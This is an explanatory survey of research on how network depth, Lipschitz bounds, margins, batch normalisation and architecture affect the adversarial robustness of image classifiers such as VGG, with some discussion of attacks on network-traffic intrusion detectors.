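Suppose the correct class scores 12 and the runner-up scores 2. The decision cannot change until another class catches up with the correct one. The shortest move of the score vector that produces a tie takes both scores to 7. Each changes by 5, so the vector moves by √(5² + 5²) ≈ 7.07, which is the score margin of 10 divided by √2. Any class further behind would need a longer move. If M is the score margin, a successful attack therefore needs L‖δ‖ ≥ M/√2, and no perturbation shorter than

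M / (√2 · L)

can change the decision.

Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) proved this guarantee in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, and Avant and Morgansen (2021) gave a second proof using the halfway argument in *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks*. Tsuzuku and colleagues also gave a tighter version for networks that end in a fully connected layer, as VGG does. This version replaces √2·L with the Lipschitz constant of everything before that layer, multiplied by the distance between the two classes' weight vectors. When two classes have similar weight vectors, their scores rise and fall together, so it is harder for an attacker to change the gap between them.

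### Multiplying the layers

If one layer stretches a change by a factor of at most 2 and the next by at most 3, the two together stretch it by at most 6. Likewise, for any number of layers, L is at most the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants.

For a layer that computes Wx + b, the bias b cancels when we compare two inputs, so the Lipschitz constant is the largest singular value of W, written ‖W‖. A convolution is also a matrix multiplication, but its matrix is usually too large to store, so programs find its norm by power iteration. They start from a random input, apply the layer and then its transpose, rescale the result to length 1, and repeat. The input gradually aligns with the direction that the layer stretches most.

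ReLU has a Lipschitz constant of 1 because setting negative values to zero never moves two numbers further apart. VGG's max pooling also has a constant of 1. The maximum of a 2×2 square cannot change by more than the largest change inside the square, and each value belongs to only one square, so no change counts twice. When windows overlap, a change can count more than once. Avant and Morgansen showed that the constant is then √n, where n is the largest number of windows that share one value. With 3×3 windows placed two positions apart, n is 4 and the constant is 2.

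With a norm of 1.5 in each of 16 layers, L is at most 1.5¹⁶ ≈ 657. An image with a score margin of 10 then has a guaranteed radius of 10/(1.414 × 657) ≈ 0.011. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the guarantee covers a change of one 8-bit level in each of seven of the 150,528 input values. With the same norm and margin, the radius would be 0.082 for 11 layers and 0.0032 for 19.

These numbers only limit how fragile the network can be, so they don't show that depth makes networks fragile, even though they seem to. There is no adversarial example within a distance of 0.011, but the nearest one could be at 0.012 or at 5, and the calculation doesn't determine where.

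The product of the layers' norms can be far larger than the network's true Lipschitz constant. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer halves the first and doubles the second. Each layer has a norm of 2, so the product is 4, but together they return every input unchanged, so their true constant is 1. Eight such pairs make a 16-layer network with a product of 65,536 and a true constant of 1.

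### Layer norms in trained networks

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, which introduced the term "adversarial examples", Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) computed the norms of AlexNet's layers. The norms were 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11 for the five convolutional layers and 3.12, 4 and 4 for the three fully connected layers. The product of all eight is about 793,000, of which the convolutional layers contribute a factor of nearly 16,000. Szegedy and colleagues counted each of AlexNet's three overlapping pooling layers as 1. With a constant of 2 for each, the bound rises to about 6.3 million.

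Even with the smaller figure, a score margin of 10 guarantees a radius of only 0.000009. The adversarial examples that Szegedy and colleagues found for AlexNet had an average distortion of 0.0065 per input value. This is an ℓ2 length of roughly 2.5, nearly 300,000 times the guaranteed radius. The true distance to the boundary lies between the two. Szegedy and colleagues warned that large bounds do not imply that adversarial examples exist, though small bounds do rule them out.

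Published Lipschitz bounds for AlexNet differ widely. *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) estimated 2,510, while Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, obtained 36.2 million. Different trained weights and different methods can both contribute to such a gap. The first paper also gives 9.67 × 10¹² for GoogleNet, a deeper network, but comparing two architectures by such loose bounds provides poor evidence about depth.

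### How the looseness grows with depth

Scaman and Virmaux proved that computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even for a ReLU network with two layers of weights, so no efficient method is likely to exist for large networks. But for inputs with only two coordinates, a program can search a fine grid of points for the steepest slope. Scaman and Virmaux trained fully connected networks with 20 units per layer on such inputs and compared the grid search with two upper bounds, the product of layer norms and SeqLip. SeqLip bounds neighbouring layers together, so it captures part of the cancellation between them.

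| Layers | Product of layer norms | SeqLip | Grid search | Product ÷ grid search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33.0 | 21.5 | 6.56 | 5 |
| 5 | 134 | 72.9 | 7.1 | 19 |
| 7 | 295 | 130 | 6.51 | 45 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 | 1,126 |

From 4 to 10 layers, the product grew almost 600-fold while the steepest slope grew 2.6-fold. Most of the apparent effect of depth therefore came from the bounding method. The slope still rose at 10 layers, but this was a single small experiment on artificial data.

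The same comparison is harder to make on images. Scaman and Virmaux trained convolutional networks on MNIST, and the product rose from 174 with 4 layers to 4.5 million with 10, while the steepest slope found by random search rose from 25.5 to 107.8. These slopes are lower bounds on the true constant and are probably too low, since the same search underestimated it in the two-coordinate networks. The true constant could therefore have grown by much more than a factor of four, or by less.

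The product bound is loose because the directions that successive layers stretch most usually do not line up, and ReLU can turn a vector only to a limited extent, by setting some of its coordinates to zero. Scaman and Virmaux calculated the effect for an idealised case in which each layer has one dominant direction and these directions are random. Even the most favourable choice of active units then preserves only 1/π of the stretch from one layer to the next, so over 16 layers the product would overstate the Lipschitz constant by a factor of π¹⁵, about 29 million. Trained layers have more than one important direction and are not independent, so the real overstatement should be smaller. SeqLip lowered the AlexNet bound only from 36.2 million to about 5.45 million, and Scaman and Virmaux left open whether the true value is close to that.

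Tsuzuku and colleagues measured the sources of this looseness in a network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers. The median guaranteed radius was 0.012, while DeepFool found adversarial examples at a median distance of 0.97, about 80 times as far. Replacing the product of the layers' Lipschitz bounds with an estimate of the whole network's Lipschitz constant accounted for a factor of 39.9. Using the steepest slope near each image instead of the steepest slope anywhere accounted for a further factor of 1.13, leaving a factor of 1.82 between that estimate and DeepFool's result. The researchers estimated the slopes from gradients at random points, which can miss the steepest ones, so the factor of 39.9 may be too high.

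Avant and Morgansen calculated a guarantee for VGG-16 that depends on the image. For a given image and perturbation size, they worked out the highest value each unit could reach before ReLU. A unit that cannot rise above zero stays off, so its weights drop out of the calculation. If a unit's value before ReLU starts at −1 and can rise to at most 1, a rise of 2 increases its output by only 1, so the unit counts with a factor of ½. They then enlarged the perturbation until the guarantee failed.

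This computation took 52 minutes for one image and one perturbation size on VGG-16. It gave a lower bound on the smallest adversarial perturbation that was orders of magnitude larger than the bound from the plain product. The bound guarantees safety within a radius but does not estimate where the decision boundary lies. As the allowed perturbation grows, more units can switch on, and the advantage over the plain product disappears. In networks trained to have small Lipschitz constants, the guaranteed radius is much closer to the size of the smallest perturbation that attacks find.

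### Why a large score margin is not enough

Training usually increases the score margin, which the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) calls the class margin or logit margin. But it can raise the Lipschitz constant at the same time.

In a 16-layer ReLU network without bias terms, multiplying every weight by 1.1 multiplies both the score margins and the Lipschitz constant by 1.1¹⁶ ≈ 4.6. The training loss on correctly classified images falls, although the decision boundary has not moved. In a deeper network, a smaller change in the weights inflates the margins by the same factor. Tsuzuku and colleagues pointed out that, by the same argument, a small Lipschitz constant alone does not make a network robust.

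Even without rescaling, a larger score margin can disappear within a smaller distance, because the score gap within one network can be steep near one image and shallow near another. If the gap falls by 100 per unit of distance from the first image and by 10 per unit from the second, a score margin of 20 disappears at a distance of 0.2 and a score margin of 5 at 0.5. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of networks with built-in Lipschitz bounds, notes that a standard network can have a much larger score margin than a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 and still lose it within a much smaller distance.

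### The implicit bias of gradient descent

If the bias of gradient descent favoured networks with large input margins, standard training would produce robustness without being designed to.

Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, proved a result about networks in which multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the output by a fixed power of c. The result covers fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks of any depth, including a 16-layer VGG without biases, for which the power is 16. It concerns the normalised margin, which is the smallest score margin over the training images divided by the length of the whole weight vector raised to that power. Rescaling the weights does not change the normalised margin.

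They showed that once the training loss is low enough, further training keeps increasing a close approximation of the normalised margin. The direction of the weights approaches a point that satisfies the KKT conditions, which are first-order conditions for a maximum. Such a point need not be the best solution, or even the best one nearby, just as a point with zero gradient need not be a maximum.

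For fully connected networks, a larger normalised margin implies a larger guaranteed radius. If a network has K layers and a weight vector of length ‖θ‖, the product of its layer norms is at most ‖θ‖ᴷ/K^(K/2). For two classes and one output, the input margin is therefore at least K^(K/2) times the normalised margin. But this guarantee uses the same loose product as before, so the boundary can stay close to the images even when the normalised margin is as large as possible.

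*Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) proves that gradient methods can converge to non-robust two-layer ReLU networks even when robust ones exist. The proof considers m training images, represented as nearly perpendicular d-dimensional vectors of length √d, with a substantial share in each of two classes. Some two-layer networks classify all of these images correctly and resist perturbations of order √d, which is comparable to the length of the images. Yet every network that satisfies the KKT conditions for margin maximization changes its decisions after a perturbation of order √(d/m), and the same perturbation direction changes the decision for every training image in a class.

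A linear classifier shows where √(d/m) comes from. If the images are exactly perpendicular and the weight vector is the sum of the images in the first class minus the sum of those in the second, every image gets a score of d or −d, depending on its class. The weight vector has length √(md), so each image lies d/√(md) = √(d/m) from the boundary. With 100 images, that is a tenth of an image's length. A network could instead have one hidden unit per image, with a threshold that keeps the unit off unless the input strongly resembles that image. If the threshold is halfway between zero and the unit's input for its own image, an attacker has to move the image by about half its length to switch the unit off.

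Later work extended this idea to clusters of similar images. Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, showed that two-layer ReLU networks trained on such clusters can classify new images well yet remain highly vulnerable to small perturbations. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, analysed how this vulnerability develops during training. When each class contained several clusters with perpendicular centres, gradient descent gave each hidden unit weights that combined the centres of many clusters. Shifting an image slightly against this average weakens the evidence from all those clusters at once.

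Li, Pan and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network learns the clusters separately if the training labels identify each image's cluster. Merging the network's outputs into the original two classes gives a classifier with the best possible robustness in their setting. The more detailed labels improved robustness without additional layers.

It is unclear how much of this carries over to VGG. Lyu and Li's theorem allows depth but concerns the normalised margin, while the theorems on input margins cover two-layer networks and artificial data. Bau and colleagues found units in VGG-16 for particular objects and parts, which do not look like simple averages over a class. But a unit that responds to aeroplanes in photographs can still have weights that let many small pixel changes add up to a large effect. None of these results establishes whether extra layers would strengthen or weaken the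 averaging.

### The law of robustness

A network might also be fragile because it has too few parameters to fit its training data smoothly. *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) gives a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant of any model that fits noisy labels more closely than the noise should allow. With n training examples, d input dimensions and p parameters, the bound is of order √(nd/p). About n parameters can be enough to fit the labels, but keeping the Lipschitz constant moderate takes about n·d.

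Bubeck and Sellke derived a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant L by counting functions. They assumed that the data satisfy isoperimetry, which means that a smooth function is close to its average on almost all inputs. Points spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere have this property. If the inputs are scaled to length about 1 and the labels to between −1 and 1, a function with Lipschitz constant L typically strays from its average by only L/√d, and the probability that it matches one noisy label is roughly e^(−d/L²). For n independent labels, the probability is roughly e^(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent about eᵖ meaningfully different functions, ignoring logarithmic factors. For one of them to fit the labels, p must be at least about nd/L², which rearranges to L ≥ √(nd/p).

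ImageNet's usual training set has about 1.3 million images, so for VGG-16 the product nd is about 2 × 10¹¹, or about 1,400 times its 138 million parameters. The limit on L is then about 37, up to a constant factor. With images of length 1, a function this steep can fall from 1 to 0 only over a distance of at least 1/37, or 2.7% of the image's length. Fawzi and colleagues measured a relative distance of 0.3% for VGG networks. The shortage of parameters alone therefore does not force the boundary to be this close, unless the unspecified constant is large. Photographs also vary in far fewer ways than their pixel count suggests, which would weaken the limit further.

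The law's limit depends much more on the number of parameters than on the number of layers. VGG-19 has 8% more parameters than VGG-11, which lowers the limit by only 4%. Depth also has a modest effect in the proof, because a small change to a deep network's weights can change its function a great deal, which raises the count of distinct functions. This loosens the limit by a factor of at most about the square root of the depth, but it gives no reason to think that deeper networks are smoother. Under the law's assumptions, a large parameter count is necessary for smoothness but does not guarantee it.

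*Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) describes two extensions of Bubeck and Sellke's result. One replaces squared error with a broad family of losses, including common ones for classification. The other, by Wu and colleagues, drops the isoperimetry assumption and applies to any data within a bounded region, but its limit grows only as n^(1/d), where n is the number of images and d is the input size. For ImageNet and VGG, n^(1/d) is 1.0001, so even adding many more images would hardly change the limit.

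### The link to robust generalisation

The law of robustness concerns how a model fits its training data. Bubeck and Sellke left open how it relates to robust generalisation, which is whether a model that resists attacks on its training images also resists attacks on new ones. More and colleagues connected the two for squared loss.

They start from the idea that a smooth model that fits noise will look more robust in training than it is on new data. Suppose label noise alone gives every model an expected squared error of at least 0.25 on new data, and one model has an error of 0.04 on its training data. If an attack of size ρ can move the model's output by at most Lρ = 0.1, the training error under attack is at most (√0.04 + 0.1)² = 0.09. The error on new data under attack is still at least 0.25, which is at least 0.16 higher.

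A gap of this size requires a flexible class of functions. More and colleagues measured flexibility by Rademacher complexity, which is how closely the best function in a class can match random plus and minus signs on the training points. Functions with a small Lipschitz constant L match such signs poorly, so the gap puts a lower limit on L. When they considered all functions with a given Lipschitz constant, the limit remained of order n^(1/d) with or without attacks. When they included only functions with a small loss under attack, the limit depended on the attack size ρ and on how small that loss was.

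More and colleagues interpret the second result as a change in the order of the Lipschitz constant, but their formulas support a weaker conclusion. A function with a small loss under attack also has a small loss without one, so their bound for ρ = 0 applies to the same functions. That bound is higher than the one for any positive ρ, so the dependence on ρ comes from the method of proof and need not reflect how smooth the functions are. The bound also does not include the number of parameters or layers. As More and colleagues note, the parameter count enters only under a further assumption about the data, such as isoperimetry.

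## Networks of different depth compared under attack

The law of robustness depends only weakly on the number of layers, and guarantees built from layer norms are too loose to rank deep networks. A more direct approach is to train networks of different depths on unaltered images, attack them and compare the results. Researchers have done this with digits, small photographs, ImageNet and records of network traffic, and they disagree about whether depth helps.

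### Depth with accuracy held equal

Fawzi and colleagues trained convolutional networks with one, two and three hidden layers on all ten classes of CIFAR-10. Each hidden layer applied 50 filters of 5×5, then ReLU, then 3×3 max pooling with a stride of 2. Deeper networks usually classify better, so the researchers stopped training early where necessary so that all three had an error rate of about 35%. They then ran DeepFool on each network and divided the length of the change it found by the length of the image.

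The second layer increased this relative distance considerably, the third only marginally. Changing the number of filters in a network with one hidden layer left the distance almost the same. All the distances were small, and Fawzi and colleagues did not consider any of the three networks really robust.

Even at equal accuracy, the networks differ in more than depth. Each hidden layer adds a pooling stage, and the two together enlarge the region of the image that a unit can use. The receptive-field formula gives a region of 7×7 pixels after one hidden layer, 19×19 after two and the whole 32×32 image after three. The gain from the second layer could therefore come from the larger region, which a single layer with larger filters could also cover. Because of early stopping, the deeper networks also probably trained for less time, which may affect the input margin.

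Fawzi and colleagues measured the same relative distance, about 0.003, for VGG-16 and VGG-19 on ImageNet. The random-network estimate of 1/√d is also the same for both networks, because it does not depend on the number of layers. The researchers concluded that extra layers help a shallow network but make only a moderate difference once a network is deep, though their evidence for deep networks is a single pair that differs by three layers.

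### VGG networks with 8 to 19 layers

Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2019) tested a wider range of depths in *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability*. They attacked VGG networks they had trained on CIFAR-10 and pretrained VGG networks for ImageNet, both with and without batch normalisation. They used 20-step PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03 for CIFAR-10 and 0.01 for ImageNet. They had rescaled the pixel values to have a variance of 1, so if the budgets apply to the rescaled values, they equal roughly two 8-bit levels for CIFAR-10 and half a level for ImageNet.

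Each cell in the table gives accuracy on clean images, then accuracy under PGD. The ImageNet figures are top-5 accuracy, the share of images for which the correct class is among the network's five highest-scoring classes.

| Network | CIFAR-10, no batch norm | CIFAR-10, batch norm | ImageNet, no batch norm | ImageNet, batch norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-8 | 89.3% → 55.6% | 90.5% → 40.6% | – | – |
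| VGG-11 | 90.4% → 53.7% | 91.2% → 43.8% | 88.6% → 37.1% | 89.8% → 26.1% |
| VGG-13 | 91.7% → 40.3% | 93.0% → 28.5% | 89.3% → 29.2% | 90.4% → 20.6% |
| VGG-16 | did not train | 92.8% → 28.9% | 90.4% → 32.8% | 91.5% → 22.0% |
| VGG-19 | did not train | 92.7% → 30.0% | 90.9% → 34.2% | 91.8% → 24.5% |

VGG-13 is clearly less robust than VGG-11 in all four columns. Where there are results for deeper networks, they are slightly more robust than VGG-13 but less robust than VGG-11. Differences in clean accuracy do not explain the pattern. Among ImageNet images that the networks without batch normalisation classified correctly, the share still classified correctly under attack was 42% for VGG-11, 33% for VGG-13, 36% for VGG-16 and 38% for VGG-19. On CIFAR-10, the drop from VGG-11 to VGG-13 is far larger than the variation between training runs. For ImageNet there was only one trained network of each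 kind, so the smaller differences among VGG-13, VGG-16 and VGG-19 could be due to chance variation in training.

The position of the added layers may matter more than their number. VGG-13 has one more convolutional layer than VGG-11 in each of the first two blocks, while VGG-16 and VGG-19 add layers in the last three. In these results, robustness fell when layers were added early and rose a little when they were added late. Galloway and colleagues did not vary position separately, so this is only a hypothesis, but it would explain why the number of layers predicts robustness so poorly.

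Depth had a different effect on resistance to random noise. With Gaussian noise added to the ImageNet photographs, the accuracy of networks without batch normalisation rose steadily from 49.2% for VGG-11 to 64.9% for VGG-19. The argument from abstraction roughly predicts this gain for random changes, but the gain does not carry over to adversarial ones. Fawzi and colleagues proved that a linear classifier tolerates random noise about √d times as large as the smallest adversarial change, so a network can become much more resistant to noise while its decision boundary stays close to the images. Depth did not always help against noise either, as accuracy on noisy CIFAR-10 images fell from 81.7% for VGG-8 to 77.8% for VGG-13.

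Juraev, Abuhamad and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Architectural Modifications on Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness*, found that attacks on deeper VGG networks succeeded less often and took longer, while the amount of noise in the attacked images stayed stable. They attacked VGG-11, VGG-13, VGG-16 and VGG-19, with and without batch normalisation, using FGSM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner. They used 1,000 ImageNet images, one from each class, and kept only images that every network in the study classified correctly.

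Of these three measures, only the success rate supports the claim that depth helped. Attacks should take longer on a larger network anyway, because each step runs the whole network and VGG-19 needs 2.6 times the computation of VGG-11. The noise measure was one minus the structural similarity index, which compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two images. For FGSM and PGD, the perturbation budget largely fixes this value in advance. Carlini-Wagner searches for a small change, so stable noise under that attack would suggest that the input margins were similar at all four depths.

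Galloway and colleagues found VGG-11 to be the most robust, while Juraev and colleagues found that robustness increased with depth. The two groups probably attacked the same networks, since both used pretrained PyTorch models and their clean accuracies nearly match, but they used different images, attacks and definitions of a correct answer. If the effect of depth depends on such choices, it is unlikely to be large.

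Galloway and colleagues also trained fully connected networks on MNIST, all with 384 units per layer and some with more than 50 layers. Without batch normalisation, accuracy under noise and under an iterative gradient attack rose with depth. Unlike VGG networks, these networks have no convolution or pooling. Galloway and colleagues described their tests as a way to expose differences, not a formal security evaluation. In such deep networks, a gain measured with a single gradient attack could arise partly because the gradients no longer guide the attack well.

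### Batch normalisation

Batch normalisation had a more consistent effect than depth. It made every VGG network that Galloway and colleagues tested slightly more accurate on clean images and considerably less accurate under PGD. On ImageNet, it reduced accuracy under attack by between 8.5 and 11 percentage points.

Batch normalisation often allows a higher learning rate, and the CIFAR-10 networks in the table used a higher rate with it, which could have caused the difference. However, in a separate experiment that used the same rate for both versions of VGG-8, batch normalisation still reduced accuracy under PGD from 52.9% to 35.7%. On street-view house numbers, it reduced VGG-8's accuracy from 27.1% to 10% under an ℓ∞ attack and from 22.0% to 1.6% under an ℓ2 attack. Attacks transferred from other networks gave results consistent with the direct attacks, so gradient masking is an unlikely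 explanation.

Juraev and colleagues measured much smaller effects. Batch normalisation raised the attack success rate by 3.93 percentage points for FGSM, 0.63 for PGD and 1.80 for Carlini-Wagner. They suggested that batch normalisation may encourage gradient masking, but masking makes gradient attacks fail more often, so it would have lowered these success rates. *Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability* (2020) reports the same harm from other kinds of normalisation. It attributes the harm to a shift towards non-robust features, which help classification but which small changes can disrupt.

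Galloway and colleagues proposed that batch normalisation removes information about distances. It gives every unit the same mean and variance across a batch, so in later layers these quantities no longer reflect how far apart two groups of images were. They illustrated this with an untrained linear network and two classes of points in the plane. The classes had mixed by layer 14 with batch normalisation, but stayed separate at any depth without it.

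Under PGD attack, the accuracy lost to batch normalisation did not grow with depth. It should have grown if each normalised layer added to the damage, and the theorem by Soleymani and colleagues allows for exponential growth. On CIFAR-10, batch normalisation lowered accuracy by 15.0 points for VGG-8, 9.9 for VGG-11 and 11.8 for VGG-13. On ImageNet, it lowered accuracy by 11.0 points for VGG-11, 8.5 for VGG-13, 10.9 for VGG-16 and 9.7 for VGG-19. The loss did grow with depth in one comparison under random noise. On a standard set of corrupted CIFAR-10 images, batch normalisation lowered accuracy under Gaussian noise by 9 points for VGG-8 and 21 for VGG-13.

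Batch normalisation can easily distort a comparison of depths, because deep networks often need it to train. With standard He initialisation, VGG-13 was the deepest network that Galloway and colleagues could train on CIFAR-10 without it. Accuracy under attack fell from 55.6% for VGG-8 without batch normalisation to 30.0% for VGG-19 with it, but adding batch normalisation to VGG-8 accounts for 15 of those 25.6 points, so the 11 extra layers cannot explain the whole drop.

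### Comparisons across architectures

Comparisons beyond the VGG family can include networks much deeper than VGG-19, but those networks also differ in other aspects of their design. Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2016), in *Are Accuracy and Robustness Correlated?*, tested AlexNet, VGG-16, VGG-19, two versions of GoogLeNet, and ResNets with 50, 101 and 152 layers. They used 10,000 ImageNet training images that all eight networks classified correctly. Each of their three attacks computed one direction and moved the image along it until the predicted label changed. The first was FGSM, the second used the gradient itself instead of its signs, and the third also raised the score of the most similar wrong class.

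Fooling more accurate networks generally took larger changes to the image. For one photograph of a tiger shark, the change had an ℓ2 length of 15.8 for VGG-16, 111 for ResNet-50 and 166 for ResNet-152, on the 0–255 pixel scale. Rozsa and colleagues suggested that accurate networks learn features that separate the classes better. VGG-16 and VGG-19 had almost equal error rates, 31.6% and 31.5%, so this pattern gives no reason to expect a difference in robustness between them.

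Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, found the opposite relationship. They tested 18 ImageNet networks from seven families on 1,000 validation images, excluding any that a network already misclassified. Their main attacks were targeted, meaning that they tried to make the network predict a randomly chosen wrong class. They used an iterated version of FGSM to find small ℓ∞ changes and Carlini-Wagner to find small ℓ2 changes, and both succeeded on nearly every image. They also calculated CLEVER scores, which estimate a lower bound on the smallest adversarial change without running an attack.

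AlexNet, the least accurate of the well-known large networks, was the most robust. For six of the 18 networks, including both VGGs, Su and colleagues fitted the formula

ℓ∞ distance = 0.029 · ln(classification error) + 0.062.

Halving the error lowers the distance by about 0.02. The formula gives a distance of about 0.026 for both VGG-16 (71.5% accuracy) and VGG-19 (71.1%). It gives 0.038 for AlexNet, 0.018 for a 152-layer ResNet and 0.011 for NASNet, the most accurate network in the study. The pattern was similar on the 327 images that all 18 networks classified correctly, so the relationship does not come from using different images for different networks.

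The formula is weaker evidence of a trade-off than it looks because the six networks form a Pareto frontier. None of the 18 networks beats any of the six on both accuracy and robustness, so among the six, higher accuracy must go with lower robustness. MobileNet-0.50-160, which is not on the frontier, was among the most vulnerable networks despite having only 59.1% accuracy. The formula also cannot hold at every accuracy, since it predicts a distance of zero at 88%, which later ImageNet classifiers have passed.

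Much of the disagreement between the two studies could come from their different attacks. A search along one fixed direction overestimates the distance to a curved decision boundary, by more for some networks than for others. ResNets could look robust in such a test because the initial gradient is a poor guide to their nearest boundary. The iterated attacks that Su and colleagues used can correct their direction at each step, so the distances they found deserve more weight. But their main results measure the distance to a randomly chosen class, which is usually farther away than the nearest boundary.

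Su and colleagues found that networks within a family had similar robustness despite differences in depth and size, so architecture mattered more than either. Deeper ResNets, DenseNets and Inception networks had slightly larger ℓ∞ distances than shallower ones in the same family, but the researchers did not report such a gain for VGG. The ResNets provide the clearest evidence on depth, because the DenseNets also differ in width and each Inception version changes the design. However, ResNets have shortcuts around their layers, so their result may not apply to a plain stack like VGG.

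The most consistent result so far is that VGG-16 and VGG-19 are about equally robust. Fawzi and colleagues measured equal distances for the two networks, Su and colleagues found similar robustness across the VGG family, and Galloway and colleagues found a difference of 1.4 points without batch normalisation and 2.5 with it.

### Transfer between VGG and other networks

Su and colleagues also used each network's adversarial images to attack the other 17, which gave 306 ordered pairs of networks. Images made on VGG-16 or VGG-19 fooled other networks significantly more often than images made on any other family. Images made on VGG-16 transferred very well to Inception-v2, but those made on Inception-v2 transferred poorly to VGG. Su and colleagues suggested that VGG's simple convolutional design might be the reason.

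Adversarial images made on one VGG network with the iterated FGSM attack and a budget of 0.3 fooled VGG networks of other depths close to 100% of the time. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, this budget allows plainly visible changes of up to 77 levels in an 8-bit image. Rozsa and colleagues instead used changes just large enough to fool the network on which the images were made. With FGSM, 29.0% of the images made on VGG-16 also fooled VGG-19, and 27.6% of those made on VGG-19 fooled VGG-16. The rates were 14.2% and 12.9% between the two versions of GoogLeNet, and 12.1% from ResNet-101 to ResNet-50.

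Both studies suggest that the three extra layers of VGG-19 leave many of VGG-16's weaknesses in place. The size of the overlap depends heavily on how much the attack is allowed to change the image, because a change that takes an image far past one network's boundary is more likely to cross another's. It also depends on the type of attack. Su and colleagues found that FGSM images transferred best, followed by iterated FGSM images and then Carlini-Wagner images. The smallest change that fools one network may fit that network's boundary too closely to fool another.

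### Intrusion detection

The strongest recent evidence that depth harms robustness comes from outside image classification. In *Exploring the Effect of DNN Depth on Adversarial Attacks*, elShehaby and Matrawy (2025) trained fully connected networks with one to five hidden layers to separate hostile from harmless network traffic, using 78 features of each connection. They also trained networks with the same hidden layers on MNIST and attacked both groups with FGSM. The table gives the share of hostile traffic that the traffic classifiers still detected and the accuracy of the MNIST networks.

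| Hidden layers | Hostile traffic caught, ε = 0.06 | Hostile traffic caught, ε = 0.1 | MNIST, no attack | MNIST, ε = 0.04 | MNIST, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.8% | 70.0% | 88.3% | 76.4% | 35.3% |
| 2 | 97.8% | 53.3% | 88.9% | 76.5% | 42.5% |
| 3 | 95.6% | 28.5% | 87.4% | 74.9% | 47.9% |
| 4 | 95.4% | 32.5% | 90.7% | 75.0% | 50.1% |
| 5 | 59.2% | 0.0% | 89.5% | 73.4% | 45.1% |

At the larger budget, the network with one hidden layer still caught 70% of the hostile traffic, while the network with five hidden layers caught none. All five networks had caught at least 99.9% of it before the attack, so differences in initial accuracy do not explain the result. On MNIST, depth had a modest effect, and its direction depended on the budget. The deepest network was 3 points worse than the shallowest at ε = 0.04 and 10 points better at ε = 0.1. The MNIST networks also performed poorly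 before any attack, falling short of the 97% accuracy that networks of this size normally exceed.

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2026) reports a larger study of about 2,200 configurations of traffic detectors, which varied the number of features, the activation function, the attack and the attack budget. The attacks' average success rate rose with depth under FGSM and under PGD with and without a random start. It rose for ReLU and two other activation functions, though ReLU networks were the least vulnerable. The harm from depth in the earlier study was therefore not specific to FGSM.

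In both studies, however, the deeper networks were also wider. The shallowest had one hidden layer of 64 units, while the deepest had layers of 64, 128, 512, 128 and 64. With 78 input features, this raises the number of parameters from about 5,000 to 153,000, so the experiments cannot separate the effect of depth from that of size.

The two researchers attribute the contrast with MNIST to the number of inputs. They argue that a detector with few features gives an attacker little to change, and that adding layers weakens this protection. An MNIST network has 784 inputs and is vulnerable at any depth. Their later experiments partly support this explanation, since attacks succeeded more often as the number of features grew from 30 to 123. If they are right, depth should matter little for VGG-16, which has 150,528 inputs. But traffic records and photographs differ in much more than their number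 of inputs, so the detector results are poor evidence about whether depth affects VGG's robustness.

### Why comparisons of depth can mislead

Clean accuracy usually changes with depth, and images that a network misclassifies before the attack count as failures in its robust accuracy. A deeper network can therefore gain robust accuracy just by classifying more clean images correctly. Fawzi and colleagues avoided this by stopping training early, while Juraev and colleagues used only images that every network classified correctly. The second approach favours easy images, which may lie farther from the decision boundary than typical ones, so its results may not hold for other images.

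Measures of robustness can also disagree even when every attack is perfect. Suppose the distances from three images to the boundary are 1, 1 and 10 for one network and 3, 3 and 3 for another. The first network has the larger average distance, 4 against 3. But an attacker with a budget of 2 can fool the first network on two images and can't fool the second on any. With a budget of 5, the first network still gets one image right and the second gets none. The MNIST results above show a reversal of this kind.

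A curve of accuracy against budget avoids the problem because it shows accuracy at all distances. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) uses such curves to compare 55 ImageNet models, including VGG-13, VGG-16 and VGG-19 with standard training. For each image, a binary search finds the smallest budget at which an attack succeeds, and the curve is computed from these values. The attacks include FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack. The study does not include VGG-11, so it cannot test the large drop between 11 and 13 layers.

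AutoAttack matters here because a weak attack can favour the network whose adversarial examples are hardest to find. *RobustBench* (2020), a public ranking of robust image classifiers, uses AutoAttack as its standard test because evaluations often overestimate robustness. In a large study, AutoAttack improved on almost all the evaluations in the original publications. The other depth comparisons in this section used FGSM, PGD, DeepFool, Carlini-Wagner or close variants.

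Depth can make gradient masking more likely without moving the decision boundary. Increasing every weight by the same percentage enlarges the class scores more in a deeper network. Larger scores make the softmax probabilities more extreme, and the gradient of the loss can then become so small that a computer rounds it to zero. Rozsa and colleagues noted that some of their attacks failed because the gradient was exactly zero at every pixel.

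The scale of a network's scores can also make results misleading when an attack has to reach a set confidence. Su and colleagues required some attacks to make the wrong class lead by 40 points. These attacks almost never succeeded on MobileNet-0.50-160, although it was one of the easiest networks to fool with a small change. Its scores may not spread far enough for such a lead.

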